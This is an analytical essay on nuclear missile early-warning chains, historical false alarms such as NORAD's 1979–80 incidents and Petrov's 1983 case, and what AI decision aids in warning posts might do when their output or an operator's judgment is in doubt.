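# When AI Decision Aids Should Let Operators Depart from Procedure in Nuclear Early Warning

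## How missile warning works and what its procedures require

Nuclear early warning systems detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. Russia inherited the Soviet system, and China is now building its own. Each system has sensors that detect launches, computers that process the data, and duty crews who judge whether an alarm indicates a real attack. The crews report to commanders and, if the alarm still seems real after checks, to the leaders who can order a nuclear response. Written procedures specify what the crews must check, what they must report and how fast.

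These systems produce false warnings of attack, and crews dismiss nearly all of them within minutes. A few have been more serious. In the best-known case, in September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported that a computer's warning of American launches was false.

AI is now entering the software that advises people in Petrov's position. These people are operators, who assess warning data and report on it but do not decide on nuclear use. The software is a decision aid, which classifies, scores or explains the data but has no authority to act. Its designers must decide what it should do when it may be wrong, or when the operator thinks it is. It could report its own unreliability, defer to the operator's doubt, or even support an operator who wants to depart from procedure. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on where the operator sits in the warning chain and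 what the rules require there.

### From the satellite to the command post

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), is the most useful public description of the American warning chain. It was written after a pair of false alarms in June 1980. The chain starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. The system then compares that heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures, so the sensitivity setting is always a compromise between missing a launch and swamping the crews with irrelevant detections.

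Ground radars come next, and they track the missile itself as a solid object. In the 1980 system, coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology. Two kinds are used because whatever fools a heat sensor will probably not fool a radar at the same moment.

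The two-sensor principle still holds. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls it a requirement of the American system, in which the current infrared satellites would probably give the first indication of an attack. It is less clear how strictly the requirement applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that an American alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. Yet in October 1979 one radar's misreading of a decaying rocket body was apparently enough to bring senior officers into a conference call, and Hays allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President. Most likely, a single sensor can prompt officials to confer, while the second determines how much confidence they may place in the warning.

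A good deal of software processes the sensor data before it reaches the crew. Saltini and colleagues describe processing units that check the data for signs of a launch or a ballistic trajectory and raise an alert when the data cross preset thresholds. According to a Defense Department memorandum on the 1980 alarms, published by the National Security Archive, this software is needed because missiles fly so fast that only a "semi-automated" system can combine the sensors' data and display them in time.

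In 1980 the results went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, did the main analysis. The others were the Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. All four posts received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD separately sent the other three its analysis of the same data as a cross-check. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, and the other posts received only NORAD's analysis of it.

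### The minutes available

The time left at each step depends mostly on where the missile is launched from. The figures below come from Hart and Goldwater and from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary.

| Moment | Land-based missile from another continent | Submarine missile fired near the coast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | about 30 minutes to impact | less, depending on distance |
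| Satellite detection | 25–30 minutes left | shortly after launch |
| Radar detection | about 15 minutes left | 3–7 minutes left |
| President's decision | 3–7 minutes available | whatever remains |

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's report therefore takes up ten to fifteen minutes of a half-hour flight. If it takes fifteen, the President's three to seven minutes leave eight to twelve for the crew's assessment, the conference call and sending any order. The presidential figure is less certain than the flight times, because it comes from a memoir in which the former CIA director Robert Gates recounts what the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski believed in 1979. Hays still gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles.

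A submarine attack leaves almost no spare time. During the October 1979 alarm, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, at four in the morning about a reported launch off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts early on, so crews might have the full warning system for only a short part of the attack.

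### The American ladder of conferences

When the data suggest a threat, or are merely ambiguous, the command posts open a formal conference call. There are three levels.

In a Missile Display Conference, the duty officers compare what their posts are receiving. The conference ends when NORAD's commander judges whether the available data indicate a threat. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 held to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats, or about twelve conferences a day in total.

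If a threat looks possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brings in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and directs the first steps to protect the forces. Hart and Goldwater listed four such conferences for 1979 and 1980. One followed real launches in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise in the Pacific produced a missile track whose possible impact area reached North America. According to a White House memorandum in the National Security Archive collection, that conference lasted five minutes, the time it took to establish that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

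The top level is the Missile Attack Conference, which brings in all the senior leaders, including the President. None had taken place by the time the senators reported.

NORAD's confidence assessment, a graded judgment of how sure the command is that North America is under attack, moves the call from the middle level to the top. Under a declassified White House notification table, also from the National Security Archive, a grade of medium or high immediately turns a Threat Assessment Conference into a Missile Attack Conference. The White House has a communications duty officer on the call during a Threat Assessment Conference, and a Missile Attack Conference brings in the national security adviser or a deputy. A decision aid that led NORAD's crew to raise its assessment from a lower grade to medium would therefore bring one of those senior officials onto the call, even though the aid had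 no authority of its own.

Other steps follow from the level of the conference, whatever the participants believe. In June 1980 the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post simply because a Threat Assessment Conference had begun, according to a declassified account at the National Security Archive. At the time, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer was under instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. The Defense Department defended this in its memorandum on the grounds that bombers now waited on the ground instead of in the air, so they had to be ready to leave on any warning, however unlikely it might seem in retrospect. After the June alarms, the instructions changed to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to first compare the data arriving directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD.

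Hart and Goldwater thought the pressure of a real attack would make a checklist indispensable, but they doubted that anyone could write one for every possible scenario. They asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between the checklist and their own judgment, but did not answer the question. Hays describes much the same ladder of conferences today, with a script for each conference and a final one for transmitting nuclear orders.

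### The Soviet chain and the preliminary command

Almost no Soviet documents on missile warning are public, so Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the system from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 1983 the early-warning satellites reported to a command post at Serpukhov-15, in the Kaluga region. That post sent the data to the command post of the early-warning army, which forwarded them with its own assessment to the main centre of the Air Defense Forces. The main centre passed any warning to the General Staff, which alone could activate the nuclear command system.

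The computers graded each alarm by size, from a single target through a group of targets to a massive launch. Some alarms apparently travelled up the whole chain automatically, and the officers' assessments followed. If that is right, an officer at the satellite post could contradict an alarm but could not stop it.

Once the General Staff had validated a warning, its duty officer would call the leadership over a dedicated network. The call probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would send what Podvig calls the preliminary command, using terminals in the Soviet version of the nuclear briefcase.

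In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command switched on the channels through which such an order could travel, but it did not launch any missiles. Podvig argues that the threshold for sending it was therefore not prohibitively high. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still choose not to. They might well have treated a single missile as an accident and not responded.

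The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central post were gone. One channel for such an order was Perimeter, a system of rockets that could broadcast launch commands directly to the silos. The National Security Archive's 2012 commentary describes Perimeter as semi-automatic and suggests that it may have reduced human safeguards to a minimum. Podvig, however, writes that Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s but it never went into operation, and that somebody in the chain would still have had to assess the situation. A false alarm that led to a preliminary command would have been very serious, but it would have gone no further without explosions on the ground.

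### What a country waits for before it launches

The danger of a mistaken warning depends on what evidence a country requires before it fires. There are three basic postures. Launch on warning means launching on sensor data alone, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means launching after the first explosions, while the attack continues, though some American sources use the term to mean launch on warning, which has caused much confusion. Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the attack and striking back with the forces that survive.

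The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to ride out an attack before retaliating. One reason was geography, since it had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders useful warning time, and satellites later did little to change that. The military also expected enough weapons to survive an attack for it to retaliate. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which it expected to lose roughly 85 percent of its mobile missile launchers and still destroy 80 targets in the United States with the rest. In the early 1980s Soviet forces began moving towards launch under attack, which still depended on detecting explosions first.

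American policy is deliberately vague. Hays finds elements of all three postures in the operational plans and notes that the government does not disclose which one it would follow.

Russian doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020, when it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment added reliable data on a massive launch or take-off of air and space weapons, a category that extends well beyond ballistic missiles. Podvig cautions that such statements may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and thinks the basic operations probably haven't changed. Still, these provisions depend on the data being reliable, so someone has to decide whether they are, and operators are closest to that question.

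A country that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating learns that an alarm was false when no warheads arrive. Under launch on warning, the leader must decide before then, so only the leader's own judgment can keep a wrong assessment from leading to a launch.

### Four acts that go by the name of breaking procedure

The word "disobedience" comes up easily in stories about false alarms, and it lumps together acts with quite different standing.

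An operator may report a dissenting assessment by passing the alarm up the chain with a statement that the operator believes it is false. Where assessment is part of the job, this follows procedure. NORAD's commander ends a Missile Display Conference by making this kind of judgment. Petrov's report in 1983 was also a dissenting assessment.

Delaying a report is harder to classify, because procedure itself requires checks that take time. The whole American ladder is in a sense an authorised delay. A delay becomes a departure from procedure when the operator lets the deadline pass in the hope that another sensor will settle the matter. The stakes depend on the type of missile, since two extra minutes are a small part of the 25 minutes' warning that a satellite gives but between a quarter and two thirds of the three to seven minutes that a coastal radar gives.

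Withholding a report means not sending it at all, which is always a departure from procedure where the rules require the report. Its effect depends on what other posts learn without the report. In the Soviet chain, the satellite post could not have recalled an alarm that had already gone up automatically by staying silent. In the American system of 1980, NORAD could not have hidden a submarine launch from posts that received the same sensor data directly. It could have hidden an intercontinental missile launch, at least until the satellite reports prompted questions, because only NORAD received the radar tracks that would confirm it.

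The clearest way to depart from procedure is to refuse an order, including a standing instruction. Operators in a warning post have no weapons to launch, so for them refusal means declining a step such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft. Whether an action counts as refusal depends on the rules in force at the time. Under the Strategic Air Command instruction in effect in May 1980, a duty officer who held the crews back to compare two displays would have been refusing an order, but a few months later the rules required that comparison.

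Therefore, only delaying past the deadline, withholding and refusing are departures from procedure. Much of the conduct people admire in past false alarms may turn out to be dissent within the rules, and an aid that supports such dissent needs far less justification than one that supports refusal.

### What AI does in warning now, and what it may do

American satellites were already automatically recognising infrared signatures in the 1970s, as Hays notes. The missile-warning software now in service belongs largely to that tradition. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Planners have preferred such software because the same input always gives the same output and people can follow the reasoning. Saltini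 and colleagues add that the American warning and attack assessment system uses automated algorithms to combine sensor feeds and characterise threats.

The clearest example of newer AI already deployed is Pathfinder, a NORAD system. Mishra and Reiner report that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that previously sat in separate systems, and that it has let operators assess threats faster. They describe a shared picture of what is happening, which does not establish that Pathfinder scores individual missile alarms.

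Beyond that the evidence is mostly about projects. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, surveys them for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation:

- In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.
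- The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would fuse satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

Agahi also discusses software that would detect faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings, but only as a possibility, and names no programme that does this. The idea is attractive for an aid that reports unreliability, but the software would need to monitor more than the sensors, because the fault behind the June 1980 alarms was in a communications computer. Agahi further suggests comparing a suspected launch with known infrared signatures. AI might do this better, but Hart and Goldwater described the comparison as routine in 1980.

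Secrecy makes it hard to know how far any of this has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is being integrated into nuclear command systems, partly because AI companies are working with American nuclear laboratories. That is an inference, and laboratory research doesn't show that warning posts use AI. US Strategic Command said in 2025 that it will use AI to speed up human decision-making, and promised to keep humans in control. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that China has a growing network of early-warning radars and satellites and that AI would help sort their data, but official detail is scarce.

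The current American infrared satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use. The newer, more numerous satellites now going into orbit may contribute data without having passed it, and Hays asks how much weight such data should carry. A fusion program must weight the data every time it produces a score, and an operator who sees only the score cannot tell what weight it used.

A decision aid for missile warning could do one or more of three things. It could warn the operator when its output deserves little trust, for instance because a sensor looks faulty or the signal resembles nothing in its training data. It could let the operator's assessment go forward in place of its own when the two disagree. It could also help the operator delay, withhold or refuse a step that procedure requires.

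## American false alarms and what duty crews did

Very few American alarms went beyond the first conference call. The counts below for 1979 and 1980 come from Hart and Goldwater. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* on 21 June that the day's Threat Assessment Conference was the third that year.

| Period | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences on a possible threat | Threat Assessment Conferences |
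| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1978, to 21 June | – | – | 3 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980, January to June | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

In the last two periods there was about one Threat Assessment Conference for every 37 display conferences on a possible threat. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, lists a fifth Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written to Brzezinski that day, reports that the alarm stayed below that level.

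The routine conferences all followed something a sensor had detected or a change in how the sensors were set up. The two most serious alarms of the period came instead from false data produced by the computers and communications equipment. NORAD officers told the senators that such false data appeared perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of it before June 1980.

### Alarms from real objects

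In October 1960 a warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, the staff quickly understood that the report was false.

Sometimes the order of events suggested that an alarm was false. The alarm of 21 June 1978 came from PARCS, a radar that detects intercontinental missiles only near the end of their flight, after the other sensors should have detected them. Odom noted that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. NORAD found a computer mistake in the PARCS system, and the conference ended after seven minutes.

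The alarm of 3 October 1979 was harder to dismiss. The radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, detected a decaying rocket body and reported it as a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles offshore. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre should "technically" have started a NUCFLASH conference, a call that would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered making the call but never did, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

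If Odom had the rules right, this is the clearest departure from procedure in the American alarms of these years. The officer withheld a required call and checked the warning partly by waiting. The missing second track was good evidence against a launch. The impact time passing without a strike was better evidence, but if a real missile had been heading for a city, the answer would have come too late to be useful. Odom didn't criticise the officer. He wrote that he could have put Brzezinski and the President on the line instantly, but that they would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made".

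"High confidence" here seems to have meant that the equipment was working, not that the object was a missile. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had also reported a track with high confidence, and Odom called that report accurate because the radar was tracking a real object, though it was another decaying space object. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a memorandum on two later alarms, NORAD reports its confidence in the system separately from its own assessment. A decision aid that displayed a single confidence score would hide that difference from the operator.

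The March 1980 alarm came from real missiles, launched from the Kurile Islands during the Soviet submarine exercise. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the Threat Assessment Conference opened, and the President's airborne command post began rolling as the conference opened. Further tracking ended the alarm, and nobody departed from procedure. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but after listening in he judged it prudent.

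### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the displays at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, of 1,400 missiles according to a National Security Archive headline. The displays showed the kind of attack American officers had trained for, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

The attack was a simulation produced by software NORAD was testing, and it "was inexplicably transferred" to NORAD's regular warning display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request had failed for lack of funds.

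The best account of what the crews did is a memorandum from Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so it began the alerting and verification steps required for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, people at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command had noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match the display. Inconsistencies also emerged at NORAD after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

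Direct comparison with the sensors settled the matter. Agreement among the command posts did not help because they were all displaying the same NORAD output, and agreement that comes from a shared source is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Accounts differ on how long the crews took. According to the same National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is almost certainly a slip. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to assess that *no* strategic attack was under way. That version fits the rest of the record. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. A judgment that an attack was under way should also have led to a Missile Attack Conference, and Brown wrote that there was none.

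Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says NORAD took only three minutes to spot and correct the error. In the Air Force Historical Foundation's account, that is how long the test data ran. The figures are compatible if they measure different things. The most likely sequence is that crews had doubts within a minute, the false data stopped after three, the conference reached its verdict before six, and NORAD issued its formal assessment at eight.

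By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the President's airborne command post, without the President. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Several retellings go further. Wright writes that bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article on a Space Force base's own website, writes that commanders notified the President and the Soviet Union responded in kind. Brown's memorandum contradicts both on the American side, stating that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to a higher alert. Brown was writing to reassure Carter, so his account calls for some caution, but he seems unlikely to have made a false statement to the President on a point so easily checked. The Soviet General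 Secretary, Leonid Brezhnev, did complain five days later. In his message, quoted in an editors' note to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he relied on "reports" of the incident and objected that nobody had told the President.

Brown conceded mistakes in launching the fighters and the command post, and said the procedures for both were under review. This suggests unclear rules more than anyone knowingly breaking them. The crews raised their doubts about the display through the conference, which was the proper place to do so.

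### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about this alarm, from Gates's memoir, fits the evidence badly. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to report 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from telephoning the President when Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems show nothing.

The alarm of 9 November came shortly before nine in the morning, according to PBS. Perhaps for this reason, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates the call to June 1980, when an alarm came in the small hours. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November alarm. Also, in June, NORAD had assessed the data as false before the conference that the White House would normally have joined.

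Odom's notes cast further doubt on the story. He did take a frightening call at four in the morning, but it concerned the Mount Hebo alarm, and he told Brzezinski about it in writing afterwards. In his note on the June alarm, which the National Security Archive quotes, he wrote, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", which reads as if he were telling someone who had not been on the call. Brzezinski may well have merged several alarms in memory. His story is poor evidence of how close a false warning came to reaching the President.

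### Test data again, March 1980

After the November 1979 false alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules had eliminated the chance of a recurrence. Four months later, test data was taken for real data twice in two days. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia followed a wrong instruction and put a switch in the wrong position.

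The crews held Missile Display Conferences over the alarms, and no forces reacted. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the crews in the first case followed directives and checklists "exactly". For the second test, NORAD had told everyone involved 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights and kept a telephone line open to all the command posts. The operators therefore knew a test was in progress, unlike the crews in November.

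### 3 and 6 June 1980

A minor false alarm preceded the June ones. On 28 May the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, and NORAD started a technical investigation. The Strategic Air Command's standing instruction called for alerting the bomber crews, but none of the accounts mentions an alert that day. If there was none, the officer may have skipped a required step, although six seconds left almost no time to take it.

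This timeline of 3 June draws on a NORAD chronology (Budura 1980, in *3/6 June False Indications*) and a reconstruction from Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Times are in Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | Displays | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | |
| 02:27 | | Strategic Air Command sends crews to bombers and tankers to start engines |
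| 02:28 | | NORAD reports all clear |
| 02:29 | Strategic Air Command's display has cleared | Crews probably shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, soon after: 220 intercontinental missiles, "already impacted" | Pentagon opens a Missile Display Conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD assesses the data as false |
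| 02:49 | | Pentagon upgrades to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | | Conference ends |
| 02:58 | | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. According to Hart and Goldwater, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, at random, in messages to different posts. NORAD could not see what it was transmitting, and its own displays showed no attack while those at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command did.

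The chip may not be the whole explanation. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces points out that stray 2s do not account for the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or for a display of six missiles on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive.

Air Force personnel told the senators that staff at every post had recognised the data as wrong within minutes, and gave three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the data differed from post to post. The last two reasons did not apply in November, when the false attack was realistic and looked the same everywhere. If an AI decision aid fed one mistaken assessment to every post, the alarm would be more like November's, and only comparing the assessment with the sensor data would reveal the mistake.

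It is unclear why the conferences went up a level after NORAD had called the data false. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer convened the Threat Assessment Conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces calls this explanation far too generous, since the officer could have ended the incident much earlier. According to NORAD's chronology, the false indications had apparently stopped at about 02:43, which makes the decision at 02:49 even harder to explain.

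One plausible reason is that the crews knew the data were wrong but did not know why, and their checklists did not let them close an alarm on that basis. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* suggests that an option such as "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. The only formal step that would settle the alarm also set aircraft moving. The Pacific Command's airborne command post stayed in the air for several hours. The President's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, but the senior watch officer held it there because the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, according to a fact sheet for Carter published by the National Security Archive.

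The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had followed standing instructions. Hart and Goldwater report that the command telephoned NORAD at the start and that NORAD said it had no sign of a launch. If so, the officer already had the correct answer before sending the crews to their aircraft, but no other account mentions the call. Like the Defense Department, the senators defended the order as prudent, and they added that starting the engines did not commit the aircraft to a mission. Carter's fact sheet also concluded that staff at every centre had performed well and followed directives.

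On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was running its computers in their 3 June configuration to find it. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes later the Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft. This time the Pentagon opened only a Missile Display Conference. NORAD gave its formal "no" about a minute and a half later, and the conference closed four minutes after the first display.

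A new secure telephone line, "Voice Tell", had probably helped. The command centres had set it up after the first alarm to pass information directly to each other and, if necessary, override false computer indications. The Strategic Air Command nevertheless stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, apparently until well after the last false numbers had gone. By then everyone knew that the system was producing errors, and *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* finds the second order to the crews, and the long wait, hard to justify. That is a fair criticism of the rules, which the officers were following.

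NORAD then changed the rules and the equipment:

- The Strategic Air Command would no longer raise its posture until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or direct sensor data arrived, according to Budura.
- NORAD replaced the imitation attack messages with ordinary line checks and gave its own crew a display of what it was sending out.
- A separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO, took software testing off the live system.

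GAO testified in 1985 that false alarms had continued after these changes and that computers at NORAD and the other commands still did not process data identically.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command should not review the failures alone. He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that a President could respond at a time of his choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

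The crews had an advantage in all these computer alarms because the sensors detected no missiles. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that a false alert could have gone much worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Kurile launches show that such a coincidence was quite possible. A crew that checked the sensors during those launches would have found real missiles in the air and would also have needed their tracks to rule out an attack.

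### The claim that NORAD punished a slow crew

Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and prominent expert on nuclear command, claimed that a NORAD crew was punished for taking too long to assess an alarm. The official accounts of 1979 and 1980 do not support this. In his memorandum on the November alarm, Brown told Carter that people "at every level" had acted responsibly and with good judgment. Hart and Goldwater thought the controllers had recognised the false data quite effectively in June, and neither they nor the GAO listed disciplinary action among the remedies.

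The claim remains unconfirmed, but these omissions don't refute it. Commanders could have removed a crew quietly, and neither a memorandum meant to reassure the President nor a report on computers would necessarily mention it. NORAD also took eight minutes to make its formal assessment in November, which would have been a natural target for criticism.

Commanders have good reason to insist on an answer by a deadline, and a penalty of this kind would help enforce it. A submarine missile has less than eight minutes of flight left when a coastal radar detects it, so a crew that takes eight minutes may leave the President no time to decide.

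What operators learned from the deadline would depend on which answers the rules accepted. The deadline would do little harm if a crew could meet it by reporting that it doubted the display and was still checking. In November the crews had grounds for such a report after about a minute. If a crew had to answer yes or no, it would learn to answer before finishing its checks, and the easiest answer to defend afterwards would be whatever the display had shown. The duty officer in the Mount Hebo alarm, who waited for a second radar, would have learned to place the call without waiting. A decision aid would increase the temptation to answer early, because it could always supply an answer within the time limit, including when it was wrong.

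## Soviet and Russian false alarms, and whether Petrov broke procedure

American officials wrote memoranda, chronologies and audits about their false alarms. The Soviet record is much thinner, though Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are now known.

The best-known false alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the command post for the early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and NATO was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

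### What the satellites detected

The Soviet military had accepted the satellite system, Oko ("Eye"), for service only in December 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. To reduce false alarms, Oko's designers pointed its satellites at the edge of the Earth, whereas American satellites looked straight down. As PBS explains, a rising missile would then stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from clouds would have to cross a lot of atmosphere before reaching the sensor.

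The satellite's viewing angle probably caused the false alarm that night. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite Cosmos 1382, the American missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds over Malmstrom could have reflected bright infrared light into the sensor. The paper describes this as a guess, but it fits the other evidence. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and the following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle.

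The computer first reported one launch. Petrov recalled in the BBC's thirtieth-anniversary article, *Stanislav Petrov*, that a siren sounded, a red screen displayed the word "launch", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

The rating was weaker evidence of a launch than it sounds. Petrov told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that he was suspicious because this one had passed them all. If the checks all used data from one satellite, as seems likely, a strong enough reflection could satisfy every check. The rating would then have meant only that the signal met the program's criteria for a launch, which is much less convincing than detection by a second kind of sensor.

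### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov was an engineer and deputy head of the department responsible for the system's combat algorithms. He told Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, that he was filling in for a friend that night and had written the instructions for the technical staff. He probably knew the software and the rules as well as almost any operator.

His crew checked the equipment and the programs and found no malfunction. Operators could also watch the picture from Oko's sensors themselves. A real launch appeared there as a bright, funnel-shaped trail, and Petrov had seen many American test launches on those monitors. This time the operators watching saw no trail.

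Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm. He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely even in 1983. His training had taught him to expect a massive first strike, and he couldn't see why anyone would start a war with five missiles. He also reasoned that attacking would be suicidal for the Americans because they had no national missile defence. The system was new, and its operators knew it had faults. Before midnight he had noticed that the line between day and night ran across the United States just as Cosmos 1382 came into position, and he thought the sharp change of light might disrupt the satellite's calculations.

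Some retellings, including those by Russia Matters and others who draw on Hoffman, add that ground radars had detected nothing. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at the time, if it was evidence at all. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so missiles on a half-hour flight would not have reached radar coverage until about 15 minutes after launch. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. In the BBC interview, he said that "satellite radar operators" had registered no missiles, but he may have meant the people watching the satellite picture.

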